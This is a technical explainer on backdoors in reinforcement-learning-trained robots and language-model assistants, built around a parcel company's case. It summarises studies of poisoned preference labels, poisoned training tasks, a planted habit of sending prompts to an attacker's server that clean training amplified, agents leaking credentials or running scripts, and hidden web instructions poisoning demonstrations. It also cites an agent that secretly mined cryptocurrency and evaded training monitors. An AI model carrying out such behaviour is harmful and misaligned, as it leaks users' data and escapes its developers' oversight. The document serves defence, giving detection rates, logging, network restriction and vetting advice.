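Plan2Cleanse tolerates false alarms better than the others because the policy's original action is always among the candidates, so a needless replan mostly wastes computing time. Chen and colleagues report no false triggers in 100,000 test episodes for the search before deployment, but they don't say how often an opponent's harmless moves set off replanning.

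### What to do after an alarm

Guo and Huang suggest switching to safe default actions, and Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person. Neither response would work for every alarm at the rates above. If the robot slowed down for two seconds after each of 216 alarms an hour, it would spend 12% of its time driving slowly. If it called an operator each time, it would keep that person busy all day.

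The parcel-robot team could match the response to the strength of the evidence. After a single alarm, the robot would save the last few seconds of observations and actions and slow down. If alarms continued for several steps, a separate controller would take over and bring the robot to a safe stop. The LiDAR-based safety program described earlier could do this if it can also steer, because a robot on a crossing should get off it before stopping.

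The suspect policy shouldn't regain control just because the alarm has ended, since the trigger may have only briefly left the camera's view. An operator should look at the recording first. If the robot stopped for a puddle, the team can add the scene to its clean data. If the operator finds a sticker or another plausible trigger, the team can test it in the second simulator and warn the operators of its other robots.

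An attacker who learns what sets off the alarm can also use it to stop robots at will, without knowing the trigger or even whether the policy has a backdoor. The team should therefore limit how long a robot waits for an operator and then let the separate controller drive it home slowly.

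## Applying the checks to language models trained with reinforcement learning

Suppose the parcel company also wants an assistant that answers customers' messages, looks up their orders and runs small programs. Its engineers download a language model, which predicts the next piece of text (a token) from the text so far, and train it further. A backdoor's trigger could be a phrase in a message or on a web page, and its target action could be a command that sends customer data to a stranger.

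### Three stages of training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The scores can come from human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt x, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model r, to score the preferred answer y⁺ above the rejected answer y⁻. Training minimises

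−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. PPO then raises the language model's scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

In maths and programming, a simple program can often check the answer, so the developer doesn't need preference data. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and each answer's score is compared with the group's average instead of a critic's estimate.

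Most parts of the robot's training have a counterpart here:

| Robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| Observation | Prompt, text so far and results from tools |
| Action | Next token, or a complete tool call |
| Reward function | Reward model or answer checker |
| Recorded driving data | Example answers and preference pairs |
| Simulator | Training tasks and the sandbox where tools run |
| Downloaded policy | Downloaded base model |

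### Mislabelled preferences

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. The annotator aims to produce a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain the word.

Altering only 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the secret word present, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of test pairs, down from 73.3%. Its accuracy didn't fall when the word was absent.

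The language model was harder to corrupt. During PPO, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers, so the language model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. The backdoor appeared only when the annotator had altered about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 conversations, although 3% was enough when PPO went through the data twice or the attacker targeted a single topic. All these results assume that the developer doesn't check the annotators' labels and reuses their prompts for PPO.

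Later experiments suggest that the share of poisoned data an attack needs depends on the rest of the training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) flipped 5% of the preference labels and found almost no effect after PPO when the fine-tuning data was clean. When they also corrupted 2% of the examples that teach refusal (90 of 4,500), the attack worked on their larger models but not on one with 1.7 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr had also put their poisoned conversations into the fine-tuning data, which may have helped their attack, but they report that it works without this step, so the two results conflict.

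DPO was easier to poison. Sanderson and colleagues reached 100% attack success by flipping 2% of the preference pairs, and 92.8% by flipping 1.5%. Corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the pairs also reached 100%. They describe this combined attack as having the same total budget of 1.5%, but its two percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs, the combined attack altered about 450 items and the 1.5% DPO attack about 640.

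The attack succeeded much less often on other models. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10% poisoned pairs gave attack success rates of 30% for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. Both models had learned to assign the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of pairs, but a model can do this and still generate neither answer.

The parcel company can reuse some of its checks for driving records, such as tracing each label to its supplier and looking for phrases that recur too often. Searching for harmful prompts won't help, because preference data for safety training is supposed to contain them. A better check is to have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, an option that Rando and Tramèr mention. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of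 DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels.

### Poisoned tasks with an untouched checker

Sanderson and colleagues argue that GRPO with an answer checker is essentially robust to poisoned preferences because it uses no outside preference labels. But the training tasks may still come from outside. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors without changing the checker, by adding about 200 poisoned items to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or programming tasks.

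Across five models, the trigger led to harmful answers 69% of the time on average, compared with 15% for models trained only on the clean tasks. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. The number of poisoned items mattered more than their share of the training data, so adding clean tasks did little to weaken the attack. The defences that Guo and colleagues tried lowered the success rate by only about 10% on average.

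The attack's main weakness is its long trigger, which is easier to detect than a single secret word. If 2% of the tasks are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 150 tasks at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned task. Verifying the checker's hash wouldn't detect the attack, because the attack doesn't change the checker.

### A habit that clean training rewards

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini, Rando and Zhang trained two models to request help from an outside server. The models were Qwen3-8B, whose weights are public, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. In this study, clean training strengthened a planted backdoor.

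The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers added conversations to the fine-tuning data in which the assistant forwards the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of answers.
2. They ran GRPO with clean tasks and honest rewards. The server returned correct answers whenever a model called it.

The share of answers that used the server rose to between 40% and 98% on training prompts and to between 13% and 30% on held-out questions. Qwen3-8B called the server in nearly all its training answers after 300 updates. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98% in one run and between 40% and 65% in three runs with different random seeds.

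GRPO's formula explains the rise. For answer i in a group, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four answers to a hard question. Three are its own attempts and receive a reward of 0, while the fourth uses the server and receives 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the server's answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to call the server and less likely to answer unaided. If all four answers were correct, each reward would equal the mean and the update wouldn't favor calling the server, so the model learns to call it from questions it can't yet answer on its own.

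A rare behavior also takes time to appear. The Qwen3-8B runs used 16 prompts per update with four answers each, or 64 answers per update. If 0.2% of answers called the server, a call would occur about once every eight updates. Each rewarded call makes the next one more likely, which fits the slow start and sudden rise in the experiments.

The published timeline is inconsistent. Lai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B made no calls in the first 144 updates, but also that calls had gained an advantage by about update 80. Calls can't gain an advantage if they never occur, so the figure of zero calls is probably rounded or based on a sample.

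In another run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% while the share of server calls rose from 2% to 97%. Accuracy on the held-out questions also improved, but the researchers had stored those answers on the server too. A developer watching only the scores would think the run had succeeded.

The researchers also built a version triggered by a standard instruction found in many public multiple-choice datasets. With that instruction in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's call rate on held-out questions rose from about 1% to 30%, and without it the rate stayed at zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without. This version needed only 30 poisoned examples for Qwen3-8B and nine for Claude Haiku 4.5.

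Each call sends the attacker the whole prompt, which may include private data. The server can also attach extra text to its correct answers. When it attached a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B copied the text into its answers, and GRPO reinforced the copied words along with the correct answer. On 103 held-out questions about printers, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. In a similar test with unsafe code, the share of held-out programming answers containing the planted flaw rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers written without the server. A control model with no poisoned examples stayed at 2%.

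### What limits the amplification

In one test, fine-tuning with a 2% poisoning rate left a habit too weak for 600 GRPO updates to amplify. This doesn't establish 2% as a safe level. The paper calls 2% a "lower" rate, but its appendix puts the poisoned share at less than 1% in the study's experiments, and the two are hard to reconcile. The version with a trigger also worked with a few dozen examples or fewer.

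The attack also depends on an open network connection during training. If the sandbox blocks the server, calls to it return no answer and the model gains no advantage from making them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the planted advertising, writing in one reply, "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab." Its safety training therefore blocked this use of the server, but the model still forwarded users' questions because nothing in a plain, correct answer looked suspicious.

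Automatic reviewers did badly. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training answers, and none of the 13 was a server call. The researchers then asked Claude Haiku to look for unauthorised actions and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 answers, only one of which was a real call (4.5% precision).

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sampled answers used the server. If a tenth of them had, flagging answers at random would have had a precision of about 10%. The paper also notes that a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably find them. Listing every outside address the model contacts would be simpler than asking another model whether an answer seems suspicious.

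### Different backdoors, different outcomes

Clean reinforcement learning doesn't amplify every backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted in models that fix software. When the model saw a certain comment in the code, it uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker altered 0.1% of the pretraining text, and the finished agent downloaded and ran a script when it saw certain file paths.

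The table compares attack success just before and after a clean reinforcement learning or preference stage. For the server attack, it gives the share of training answers that called the server.

| Source | Planted behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Ask the attacker's server for answers | 0–0.2% | 40–98% |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Send customer data to the attacker | 99.7% | 99.6% |
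| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Upload credentials | 20% | 20% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | Download and run a script | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Answer harmful requests | over 90% | near 0% |

The outcome seems to depend on whether the planted behaviour affects the reward. Asking the server raises the reward, so training spreads the habit. In *Malice in Agentland*, the reinforcement learning tasks never contained the trigger, so the leak could not affect the reward. Preference training for safety penalises harmful answers directly, and the effect apparently carried over to prompts with the trigger.

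Clean safety training appears to have removed more of the backdoor than Sanderson and colleagues claim. They argue that it only deactivated the backdoor, because the backdoor returned when they also poisoned the preference data. But in those tests, poisoned preference training replaced the clean stage. When a clean DPO stage came first, a poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor.

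The rates in the table aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt ran the attacker's command. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an 8% chance per attempt would be enough to produce their 92.7% rate. This measure makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but it is a poor measure of a single customer's risk.

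Zhan and colleagues also report that attack success rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning in one case. With only 100 test prompts, that is six more successes and could easily be chance. The same model, their largest, solved 33.7% of a set of software tasks before the attacker altered it and 6.7% afterwards, so a buyer might have rejected it anyway.

### Data, base models and environments

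*Malice in Agentland* tests three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent that uses tools or browses the web. Apart from the reinforcement learning result in the table, its experiments use supervised fine-tuning, so they mainly show what an attacker can plant before reinforcement learning starts.

A data supplier can include poisoned demonstrations. In customer-service tasks, 100 poisoned examples in a set of about 4,000 made the agent leak user data in 97% of tests. Forty examples had no effect and 80 worked only 1% of the time, so a small pilot study could miss the danger.

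A base model can already contain a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* reports that after further fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, attack success stayed above 90% in customer service and at 100% in web browsing. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, however, clean fine-tuning cut success from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The models in *Malice in Agentland* had learned from data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, which may have made their backdoors stronger. Attackers can also make a backdoor more persistent by training it to interfere less with ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues did this, 74% of attacks on their 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 20% without that preparation.

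The third route is the environment where a developer collects demonstrations. Many developers let a strong "teacher" model browse websites or use tools, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page, the teacher may follow them, and the recording becomes a poisoned example even though the attacker never touched the dataset. Training the cheaper model on the recordings raised the hidden text's success rate from 17% to 100% on customer-service tasks and from 41% to 92% on web tasks.

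Screening the recordings helped in only one case: AprielGuard, one of four screening models, caught 69% of the web recordings that contained hidden instructions, with no false alarms. It still missed about 380 of 1,242 poisoned recordings, and in an earlier test 225 poisoned examples had been enough for a backdoor to start working. The four models caught at most 8% of the examples that a supplier had poisoned directly.

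### Testing before and after reinforcement learning

The parcel company should test its assistant before and after reinforcement learning. A behavior that appears in 0.2% of answers takes about 1,500 test prompts to find with 95% confidence. If training raises the rate to 30%, nine prompts are enough. The earlier test is still useful as a baseline, because a jump in the rate between the two tests would suggest that training had rewarded the behavior.

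The test prompts should include some of the training prompts, with their standard instructions unchanged. The assistant called a server much more often on those prompts than on unfamiliar questions, and one of the standard instructions was the trigger. The assistant also needs its normal tools during the test, because it can't call a server without them.

Ordinary ability tests can't replace these checks, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models from Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and a clean model scored 58.3%.

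### Logging tool calls and restricting the network

The team should record every command the assistant runs, every address it contacts and the amount of data it sends, both during training and after release. An alert for any unknown address could catch the server habit at the first call, long before it spread. Such alerts would also catch problems that nobody planted. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an agent Alibaba was training with reinforcement learning, which opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Monitoring of the training run missed this, but the cloud provider's firewall detected it.

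Blocking unknown addresses is safer than only recording them. The training sandbox can use local copies of software packages and datasets, and the deployed assistant can connect only to a short list of permitted services. This would stop the leaks and downloads in all the attacks on tool-using agents described here, if the attacker doesn't control a permitted service.

A network block wouldn't stop a backdoor that works through approved tools. *Malice in Agentland* gives examples such as deleting data, changing permissions and sending private information through an approved email service. The parcel company should therefore have a separate program check that each action fits the customer's request, and require human approval before the assistant deletes records or sends them outside the company. A network block also can't remove a preference for unsafe code that the model has already learned.

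### Vetting third-party environments

Developers can buy or download complete training environments for language models, with tasks, tools and a checker. Their suppliers may have more power than the supplier of a robot simulator, because these environments often calculate the rewards themselves. Daze, the simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, had to work without access to rewards. No one appears to have tried a version of Daze on a language model.

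The parcel company can run the environment without a network connection and check whether it tries to connect to anything outside. It can also recalculate a sample of the scores with its own checker and search the text that tools return for hidden instructions. If the environment needs the internet, the team should ask the supplier which addresses it uses and why, then allow only those addresses.
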